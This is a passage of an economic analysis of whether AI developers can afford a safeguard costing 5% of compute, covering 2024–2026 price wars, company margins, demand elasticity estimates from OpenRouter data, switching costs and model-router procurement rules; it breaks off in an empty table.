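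Data on workplace injuries cover a wider range of companies. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. Injuries also increased after a company's cash flow fell and decreased after it rose. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), controlled for lasting differences between workplaces and found that injuries responded more strongly to changes in cash flow at companies with more debt.

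Companies also lost substantial market value as injuries increased, so cutting safety probably didn't serve shareholders well. Companies seem to have done it because they were short of money. In *The Morality of Markets*, by contrast, a company cuts back when its rivals can offer customers a better deal. An AI developer that runs short of cash might therefore drop a safeguard that would have paid for itself, even if no customer was about to leave.

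Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans, a breach that gives creditors more power to demand cost cuts. None of this research on injuries measured competition directly, and it concerns harm to a company's own employees. A company has less reason to worry about harm to strangers, so AI safeguards that protect outsiders could be more vulnerable to cuts.

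The economist Michael Keeley studied a more direct effect of competition in a 1990 paper on large US banks. New competition had made the right to run a bank less valuable, so owners had less to lose if their bank failed. Keeley measured each bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with the value in its accounts. He found that banks with more market power held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were less likely to fail.

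Banks are a special case, because deposit insurance lets them take risks partly at the government's expense. But an AI developer doesn't pay for all the harm it might cause either. If it would lose large expected profits in an accident, it has a reason to be careful, and competition weakens that reason by reducing those profits.

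## Price cuts and profit margins for model access, 2024 to 2026

A safeguard is most at risk at a company that is close to breaking even. Developers have cut their prices often since 2024, but the cuts alone don't show how close they are to that point, because prices don't show what a model costs to run. The accounts that some AI companies published in 2026 are better evidence, and they show very different margins from one company to the next.

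### Price changes since 2024

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Output tokens cost more because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Prices below are per million tokens.

The first big price war started in China. On May 6, 2024, DeepSeek, then a little-known developer in Hangzhou, released a model priced at 1 yuan per million tokens for input and 2 yuan for output. ByteDance undercut it nine days later with an input price of 0.8 yuan. On May 21, Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, or about 7 US cents, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

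In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, which had similar scores on many tests. R1 was also open-weight, so other companies could sell access to it. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million tokens of input and from $40 to $8 for output. OpenAI said o3 was the same model running on more efficient software.

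Prices for some of the best models then rose. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 for input and $10 for output, and by the first half of 2026 was charging $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The venture investor Tunguz found that Google had raised its prices too, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $2 and $12, still cost less than half as much as its main rivals. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in late 2025, to $5 and $25, and kept it there. In China, the developer Zhipu raised its API prices in early 2026 and demand still boomed, according to its chief executive in The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026). GPT-5.5 was a better model than GPT-5, so these rises show that developers could charge more for an improvement, not that the same product became more expensive.

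The next price war came in the summer of 2026. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, from $1 to 20 cents for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes both moves to competition from cheaper Chinese models. Chinese developers were also competing with each other. Mo and Baptista, reporting for Reuters, list Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the companies cutting prices.

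The cuts mostly affected cheaper models. In July, Rolfes (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* that a price cut of at least 15% on an OpenAI or Anthropic flagship model before the end of August would show that the price war had reached the top of the market. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"), lists the cut to Luna and a 20% cut to another model, Terra, but none to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Opus 5 gave Anthropic's customers a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, whose price did not change.

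Price competition continued in the autumn. In October, Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In November, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) listed aggressive price cuts among the reasons OpenAI's revenue had grown by almost 50% in three months.

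### Why a lower price need not mean a thinner margin

A price cut reduces a company's gross margin only if the price falls by a larger percentage than the cost:

new margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) × (new cost ÷ old cost) ÷ (new price ÷ old price)

Suppose the company that sells a batch of requests for $10, and spends $6 on compute, cuts its price by 80%, to $2. If its compute cost also falls by 80%, to $1.20, its gross margin is still 40%. The cost of the 5% safeguard falls from 30 cents to 6 cents but is still 3% of the price. But if the compute cost falls by only 60%, to $2.40, the company loses 40 cents on every batch even without the safeguard.

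In March 2025, DeepSeek estimated that the chips running its models cost $87,072 for one day, and that it would have earned $562,027 that day if it had charged R1's prices for every token. At those prices, which were far below OpenAI's, its gross margin would have been about 85%. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, because many people used its free app and some customers paid for a cheaper model or got a discount at night.

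Zhipu, now called Z.AI, improved its margins during the Chinese price war. According to Lee in Bamboo Works, the company reported that its inference cost per token had fallen 80% since the start of 2026 and that its gross margin on API sales had risen about 25 percentage points in a year. Its price rise early in the year probably also helped.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending also improved after it cut the price of Opus. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it was about 40 cents in early 2025 and had reached $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The compute spending includes training, so part of the improvement came from sales growing faster than training costs.

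Costs don't always fall as fast as prices. Rolfes estimates that each new generation of models costs a third to a half as much to run as the last. By that estimate, a company that cuts its price by three quarters in one generation ends up with a thinner margin.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, even though the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 had fallen roughly 1,000-fold in two years. The average stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens because customers kept moving to better models.

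### Open-weight models are much cheaper

Demirer and colleagues collected most of their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. They found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of eight benchmarks, after adjusting for other differences such as how much text a model can read at once.

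Despite this price gap, open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Many customers were paying several times the price of a model that scored as well. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may have abilities that the benchmarks miss, or that buyers worry about the reputation, privacy and customer support of the open-weight alternatives. If a closed model costs $10 a batch and an open-weight one $1.30, adding 30 cents to the closed model's price for the safeguard widens the gap from $8.70 to $9.00. The 30 cents matters more when the competitor is another closed model at $10.

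Companies that host open-weight models face much more direct competition. The number of companies selling access through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the most popular open-weight models. In an average week, hosts changed 5.5% of their prices for open-weight models, compared with 1.8% for closed ones. When Demirer and colleagues gave more weight to heavily used models, the figures were 10.5% and 0.9%.

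Prices for the same open-weight model varied widely between hosts, and faster hosts tended to charge more, so the market doesn't fully fit Bertrand competition, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most open-weight models available in late 2025 also had only one host (137 models), while just 14 had ten or more. A small extra cost is therefore most dangerous for a company that hosts a popular model and is no faster or more reliable than its competitors.

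A middleman such as OpenRouter may earn little on each sale. It charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit, or 55 cents on $10. If that $10 went to requests that need $6 of compute, a safeguard that added 5% to the compute bill would cost 30 cents. Paying for it would take more than half of OpenRouter's fee, which also has to cover staff.

### Gross margins

Only one of the two largest US developers, Anthropic, has published its accounts. It submitted a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on June 1, 2026, and filed the public version on October 26. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that its listing is now likely in 2027. Information about OpenAI's margins therefore comes from journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to people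 who have.

Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Counting all of that compute as a direct cost gives a gross margin of 52%, which is probably too low because some of the compute went to training. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the margin at 85%. If that is a gross margin for the whole company, serving customers cost about $1.7 billion in the quarter. The true margin probably lies between 52% and 85%. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* put the margin at −94% for 2024 and about 40% for 2025, so even 52% would be a large improvement on 2024.

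OpenAI's gross margin was 42% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zhang, who expected the July price cuts to put more pressure on it. About 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2026, so its margin on API sales could be quite different.

Zhipu's gross margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025, as CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports. This was partly because API and other cloud sales, which have lower margins, had become a larger share of its business. Its margin on API sales was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026, even after a 25-point improvement. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a gross profit of $20.8 million on revenue of $116.6 million, a margin of 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier.

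The table applies the formula for absorbing a cost to these margins. It treats all direct costs as inference compute, so the losses are upper limits.

| Company | Period | Gross margin | Gross profit lost by absorbing the 5% safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 52 to 85% | 1 to 5% |
| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | 39% | 8% |
| Zhipu, API sales only | First half of 2026 | 24.6% | 15% |
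| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | 17.9% | 23% |

None of these margins is as thin as the 5% in the earlier example. Hosts of open-weight models are the most likely to have margins that thin, but most are private companies that don't publish their accounts. Rolfes argues that resellers' profit on each sale has disappeared because cheap models from OpenAI and Meta now cost less than resellers have to charge, but he gives no figures for any particular reseller. Zhipu's 24.6% is a rough guide to hosts' margins, since other companies can host its open-weight models too, but a host with faster software could have a higher margin and one with expensive chips a much lower one.

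Margins also differ between models from the same company. Rolfes assumed that every leading model costs about $7 to run per million output tokens. At July 2026 output prices, the implied gross margins were 86% for Claude Mythos 5, 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but −17% for Luna and −65% for Meta's Muse Spark.

Assuming that every model costs the same to run is unrealistic for cheap models. After the 80% cut, Luna's output sold for $1.20 per million tokens, so at a cost of $7 OpenAI would lose $5.80 on every million. Luna is much more likely to be a smaller model that costs far less to run. The largest models may also cost more than $7, which would make their margins thinner than Rolfes estimates. But the general pattern agrees with the companies' accounts. Gross margins are thick for the best closed models, and probably thin for cheap models and for popular open-weight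 models with many hosts.

Customers accept high prices at the top of the market partly because tokens can be a small part of what a task costs them. Rolfes gives an example of a task that costs 60 cents per attempt with Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents with Muse Spark. He assumes that each failed attempt wastes $17 of an employee's time, and that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%. Finishing the task then costs $2.56 on average with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. If Anthropic passed on the cost of the 5% safeguard at a 72% gross margin, the price of Opus would rise by 1.4%, adding about a cent to the $2.56.

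### What large research budgets mean for safety costs

Operating margins are much lower than gross margins because developers spend so much on research and training. Anthropic has the highest operating margins. It earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, or 8% of revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the company's first operating profit. In the third quarter Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, but without the adjustments it had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. Adjusted figures usually leave out the cost of paying employees in shares.

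If all of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter had been for inference, the 5% safeguard would have cost $280 million, or 29% of its operating profit. If only $1.7 billion was for inference, the safeguard would have cost about $87 million, or 9%. Enforcing its rules on customers may cost Anthropic more than that. According to Lorica, 5 to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. At the second quarter's level of sales, that would be $580 million to $810 million. Turning these customers away would save the compute they use, however, and not all of them broke safety rules.

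OpenAI is much further from breaking even. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026) and spent $34 billion (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 its adjusted operating margin was −109%, meaning it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue of 953.9 million yuan (The Standard, *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows*).

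These losses could make a safety cost easier to bear. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI made a gross profit of $2.2 billion and spent $8.6 billion on research. The 5% safeguard would have cost at most about $175 million, which OpenAI could have covered by spending 2% less on research. Another drop of three percentage points in operating margin also won't cause a company to fail if its investors already cover billions of dollars of losses.

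A developer can't cut its research much without losing customers. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic had stopped developing models in the spring, much of that revenue might have gone to its competitors. Anthropic must therefore keep spending part of its research budget just to stay in business, and it can't divert that part to safety.

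Anthropic told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow its development unless the whole industry did, and that it played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Companies selling shares have reason to reassure investors about costs, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would do for safety.

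How long a developer can bear a safety cost depends heavily on how much cash it has. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, and Williams found that only two companies other than banks had more. If sales stayed at the second quarter's level, the safeguard would take more than a century to use up that money, even at the $280 million estimate. OpenAI doesn't expect to break even before 2029 or 2030, according to Zhang, so it depends more on investors' continuing support.

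A stock market listing could make investors less patient. Axios expected shareholders in listed AI companies to demand rising profits and wider margins, and May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted that the companies would have to raise prices. Anthropic has some protection from this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Its founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

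Google and Meta can fund their models with advertising profits, so they could bear a safety cost even if they earned nothing from selling access. They can also sell access for less than it costs their competitors to provide it, for as long as they choose. Rolfes argues that Meta is already doing this, and a smaller company competing with Muse Spark could find even a modest safeguard too expensive.

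### When chips are already paid for

According to Tully, Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of them by value. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If sales fall short, Anthropic will still have to pay for chips it doesn't need.

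These commitments change the cost of the 5% safeguard, because running it on idle chips that a company has already paid for costs almost nothing extra. A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic's profits badly, but it would also make this safeguard cheaper.

If every chip is busy and the company can't get more, the safeguard takes up 4.8% of its capacity, so it loses 4.8% of its revenue and saves nothing on compute. At a gross margin of 85%, renting extra chips for the safeguard would cost only 0.75% of revenue, so the shortage makes the safeguard more than six times as expensive. The company could recover some of the loss by raising its price, since it already has more customers than it can serve. Without a price rise, a developer with a wide margin loses more from the safeguard during a shortage than is apparent from its accounts, because each chip it uses for safety could have earned several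 times what it cost.

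## How readily business and developer customers switch models

If a developer raises its price by 3% to pay for the 5% safeguard, the sales it loses depend on its own-price elasticity. Profit margins give only a rough estimate of that elasticity. Economists have recently tried to measure it directly for companies and software developers that buy API access to models. Most of their data come from OpenRouter, which publishes the price and usage of every model it sells.

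### Hosts of the same model

Comparing prices and usage across models doesn't show how sensitive customers are to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. Suppose one model costs $1, a better one costs $2, and each has 1,000 customers. Half of the better model's customers might leave if its price rose to $2.10, even though the equal usage makes customers look indifferent to price. Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's data that even drastic cost differences don't fully shift demand, but a comparison across models can't separate the effect of price from the effect of quality.

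Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They had 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens of one model a host processed in one day, and estimated

log(tokens) = −elasticity × log(price) + other effects

The other effects include the host's speed and how much text it lets the model read at once. Without allowing for differences between models, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between hosts raised it to 1.11. The statistical error range for the last figure is about 0.7 to 1.5.

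An elasticity of 1.11 is strangely low for companies selling the same model. In Bertrand's market, a host that charged slightly more than its rivals would lose every customer. A host with an elasticity of 1.11 would earn the most by charging about ten times its direct cost, since the most profitable gross margin equals 1 ÷ elasticity, but a host with 20 competitors couldn't charge that much for long.

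Part of the explanation is that hosts also differ in speed and spare capacity. About 14% of them ran a model more than five times as fast as that model's slowest host, and a cheap host may have no spare chips for new customers.

The method probably also misses some of customers' response to price. The estimate of 1.11 relies on changes in a host's price over time, so it leaves out customers who avoid a host because it has always been expensive. It also misses many who take weeks to notice a price rise. And if hosts cut prices when business is slow, low prices will coincide with low sales, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

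OpenRouter customers can name a host or let OpenRouter's software choose one, and the software favors cheaper hosts. Some of the measured response to prices therefore comes from the software rather than from customers choosing a host themselves.

The estimate is best read as the response over days or weeks. Demirer and colleagues also call it short-run, because firms may need time to decide how much to use AI models.

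### Closed models

The price elasticity of demand for closed models is harder to measure because their prices rarely change. Lisk (2026) tried to solve this by grouping 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheapest ones, and using the average price customers paid for each product. The study, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, comes from New York University's Stern School of Business and covers 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026.

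The average own-price elasticity was 0.78. This figure depends on a guess about how many customers could have used these products but didn't. Lisk assumed the whole market was twice as large as the usage in the data. If it was only 1.5 times as large, the elasticity is 1.10. A product's average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller changes a price.

A company that wants to maximize profit can't face a price elasticity of demand below 1 in the long run. At that elasticity, it could raise its price, serve fewer requests and still bring in more revenue, so it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive to price.

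Lisk's result about where customers go is more robust, because it hardly changed under the other assumption about market size. When a product's price rose by 1%, usage of other products in the same category (open or closed) rose by an average of 0.126%, while usage of products in the other category rose by only 0.008%. A closed developer that adds the safeguard should therefore worry mainly about other closed developers. Open-weight models are far cheaper, but few of its customers seem to be choosing between open and closed models.

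### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The summer 2026 price war produced a much larger price change. From July 27 to August 14, customers could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. From July 30, OpenAI's own cuts brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with the period just before the discounts. Usage of GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched on the same day as Terra and Luna but had no discount at the time, rose by only 11%.

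These figures imply an elasticity through

elasticity = ln(new usage ÷ old usage) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

For Terra this is ln(5.6) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 1.9. For Luna it is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(10), or about 1.1. Both calculations leave out the smaller discount in the first three days.

The discounted OpenAI models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and together they had only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, so a few large customers could multiply the models' usage. Their share rose to 7.8%, while competitors' combined share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. But most competitors, with Anthropic the main exception, processed more tokens than before, so much of the growth was new work that customers might not have given to any model at the old prices.

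About 32% of the customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount used them again in the six days after it ended. Total usage was 38% higher than during the discount, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Customers still paid less than the original prices because OpenAI's own cuts remained in place. OpenRouter earns a fee on what customers spend, so it has a commercial interest in showing that discounts work.

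Customers' response to a discount of 60 or 90% is a poor guide to their response to a 3% price rise. Switching models can require rewriting and retesting a product, which can be worthwhile to save most of the bill but often isn't to save 3%. Elasticity is probably lower at first for a small price rise, and customers may leave later, when they have another reason to compare suppliers.

### New models move customers more than prices do

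Customers on OpenRouter change models quickly when better ones appear. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed in February of that year. Anthropic had up to half of all usage in early 2025, then Google took the lead with just over 40%. xAI gained a large share after launching a cheap coding model in August.

A successful launch doesn't always take customers from other companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that usage of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's coding model instead seemed to attract new usage.

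Demirer and colleagues looked at about 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would have missed customers who took months to switch. But the launches suggest that many of Anthropic's customers preferred its models to the alternatives. These customers would be more likely to accept a slightly higher price than a safeguard that made the next Claude model noticeably worse.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

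Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and brought in 96% of revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models in an average week, and about eight times as much when prices are averaged over the whole period ($1.86 versus $0.23 per million tokens). Yet open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

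Some popular closed models were more expensive and scored worse on the tests than an open alternative. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 75% on the science test and cost 18 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but was used far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving customers from such models to better and cheaper open ones would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

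They suggest that customers may stay put because of switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models or a lack of information, but they can't tell which from their data. Switching costs probably aren't the whole explanation. On OpenRouter, a customer can try another model by changing its name in the code, although the customer still has to test the new model. In Lisk's data, weekly usage tripled in six months, while open models had only about a quarter of tokens. If switching costs were the main obstacle, customers starting new projects would have chosen open models much more often.

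Demirer and colleagues raised the other possibility, that closed models are better in ways the tests miss. As support, they found that many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at the same price with better test scores. Brand can't explain this, because Anthropic made both models. But some of those customers may not have tested the new one yet.

Prices per token are also an imperfect comparison. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that a Qwen model split the same text into 34 to 40% more tokens than a DeepSeek model. A difference of that size could distort a comparison between similar prices, but it doesn't explain a sixfold gap.

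The reason customers stay with a model matters to an AI developer considering a safeguard. Higher quality helps the developer win new projects for as long as its lead lasts, but switching costs don't.

Either kind of protection may have weakened since then. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* reports that developers have been moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

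### How many firms use several models

Demirer and colleagues measured how common multihoming is using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% to slightly more than 50%. Most firms that used at least two models in June 2025 gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues concluded that most of these firms were experimenting.

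These figures are only indirect evidence of how many firms use several suppliers. Almost all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models was often using two of OpenAI's. Azure's records also can't show whether a firm was buying Claude from Amazon.

Still, a firm that gives a second supplier 5% of its work has already signed a contract and connected its software. If its main supplier raised prices, the firm could move much of the rest, so it may be able to switch more easily than its current division of work suggests.

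### What moving requires

AI developers regularly retire old models, which forces customers to switch. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used public code on GitHub to study how customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded. Of 2,236 changes that named the replacement model, only 8% moved to a different supplier. Another 16% added a second supplier, and most of the rest stayed with the same one.

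This is a good test of loyalty because these customers had to change their code anyway, although moving to the same company's next model is usually easier. Kim's sample also includes many small projects whose owners may spend too little to care about a price difference.

Switching models takes more work the more closely a product is tailored to its current model. The table gives the median number of lines of code that developers added when they replaced a retired model.

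| Type of product | Lines added |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 155 |
| Uses a model fine-tuned for the product | 693 |

Most of these changes were between models from the same supplier, so the figures probably understate how much work it takes to change suppliers. Only 3% of the changes were in products that already had software for switching between suppliers.

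When a large company switches models, testing the replacement can take more effort than changing the code. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers about 5.3 million questions a month. Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing, running costs and availability in the regions where its customers' data must stay. It then tested 11 models on about 450 questions, and three people graded 146 of the answers to check the automatic scoring.

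Verint switched from Anthropic's Claude to an open Qwen model for most of the work and an Amazon model for requests that include files, expecting equal or better quality at a lower cost. The prompt it had written for Claude worked well on the other models, and several rewrites brought no clear improvement. A company can therefore sometimes switch models without rewriting its prompts.

Verint has had to replace models about once every 12 months. A company in that position may ignore a 3% price difference during the year but consider it at the next replacement, when it is already paying for tests. It also has to repeat the tests for each product. If a company spends $7 million a year on models, split equally among 12 products, a 3% saving is worth $210,000 in total but only $17,500 per product, which may not cover a separate round of testing.

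Customers have an additional reason not to switch suppliers in the middle of a long agent task, because the current supplier can store the text it has already processed and charge much less to reuse it. In tests reported in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, the new supplier's price for unstored text was about 20 times the old supplier's price for stored text. But when neither supplier had stored the text, the new one was 44 to 47% cheaper. This switching cost disappears when the task ends.

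Contracts with cloud companies can matter more than any of this. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $5 million a year with Amazon and buys Claude through Amazon's cloud. If it switches to a model that Amazon doesn't sell, it still owes Amazon the full amount, so a 3% lower price saves it nothing until it finds another use for the commitment. Switching to another model on Amazon's cloud is much easier. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which makes it easier for new customers to adopt and for existing customers to replace.

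### What companies say in surveys

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams in large companies changed supplier in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. The figures probably come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey of more than 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies, described in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025).

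Market shares changed much faster than this suggests. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of large companies' spending on models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Total spending was also growing quickly. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) gives an increase from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. With growth that fast, a supplier can lose a large part of its market share even if every existing customer stays, because new projects go elsewhere.

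The same report says that companies choose suppliers based on performance. Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted in Willison (2024), found a more even mix of reasons for moving to a new model: security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). "Security and safety" may refer mostly to protecting the company's own data, so the 46% figure doesn't show that customers would pay for a safeguard that protects other people.

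Menlo ran these surveys itself and is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits from reports that Anthropic is winning customers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) covers the latest survey by another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to The Decoder, 65% of these companies preferred AI products from established vendors, partly because they were easier to buy and fitted better with existing systems. Both investment firms have also invested in OpenRouter.

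Unlike these large companies, many of OpenRouter's customers are young startups building apps, and programming accounts for about half of OpenRouter customers' model use. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and expect its customers to be more willing than most to try alternatives. Large companies, which more often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company, probably respond more slowly to a small price change. But when one does switch, its supplier may lose millions of dollars at once.

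### What the 5% safeguard would cost in sales

The table shows the sales a company would lose at each measured elasticity if it raised its price by 3% to cover the cost of the safeguard.

| Where the estimate comes from | Elasticity | Sales lost after a 3% rise |
|---|---|---|
| One company's group of similar models | 0.78 to 1.10 | 2 to 3% |
| Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | 3% |
| Discount on GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.1 | 3% |
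| Discount on GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.9 | 5% |

A company with a 40% gross margin does better to absorb the cost only if the elasticity is above 2.6. All of these elasticities are lower, so in the short run such a company earns more by raising its price.

The loss could grow with time. Suppose customers review their suppliers once a year, and the higher price leads an extra 3% of them to leave at each review. After five years, the company's sales would be 14% lower than without the price increase. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 5, so elasticity could be near 1 in the first year and much higher later. Companies' margins also suggest elasticities above 1. OpenAI's gross margin of 39% implies an elasticity of about 2.6, and Zhipu's 24.6% margin on API sales implies about 4.

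The uncertainty matters most for the thin-margin company in the first example. If it raised its price to cover the safeguard, it would lose 5% of its sales at the measured elasticity of 1.11, but 60% at the elasticity its margin implies. It might survive the first few weeks after the price rise and still lose most of its business within a year.

The company could lose more customers over the delay than over the price, because the safeguard reads every answer before the customer sees it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that took twice as long to start answering had about 9% less usage. The true effect may be larger, since heavy use tends to slow popular hosts down. Verint rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it typically took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to respond, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the model Verint was replacing.

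## How benchmarks and procurement rules turn small gaps into large ones

The elasticities from OpenRouter's data are averages over many customers. A single buyer often gives nearly all of its work to one model, so a slightly higher price or slightly weaker performance either makes no difference or loses the developer the whole account. The buyer's method of choosing largely determines which happens.

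### Picking the best model or setting a minimum

Suppose two models score 81% and 80% on a test, and safety training lowers the first model's score to 79%. A buyer who always takes the top-scoring model switches to the second one, while a buyer who accepts any model scoring above 75% ignores the change.

The second buyer still has to choose among the acceptable models and may take the cheapest. In that case, a small price rise can lose the sale, but a small drop in quality does not matter if the model is still acceptable. The 5% safeguard raises the price of a batch from $10 to $10.30 and leaves the answers unchanged. It makes no difference to a buyer who looks only at scores, but the developer could lose the second buyer to any acceptable model that costs $10.

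A minimum score can also exclude a model. If the second buyer required 80%, the drop from 81% to 79% would disqualify the safer model at any price.

### Where buyers use each rule

Some software applies these rules to every request. Microsoft's model router sends each request to one of 18 models, and the customer can choose among three modes. According to Microsoft, Quality mode picks the model with the highest rating for that request, regardless of cost. Balanced mode, the default, picks the most cost-effective model among those within about 1 to 2% of the best. Cost mode widens that range to about 5 to 6%.

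Suppose a model is the router's first choice in all three modes because its nearest rival is 0.5% worse and 1% more expensive. The table shows what happens if the model's developer adds a safety measure.

| Mode | Safeguard raises the price by 3% | Safety training lowers quality by 3% |
|---|---|---|
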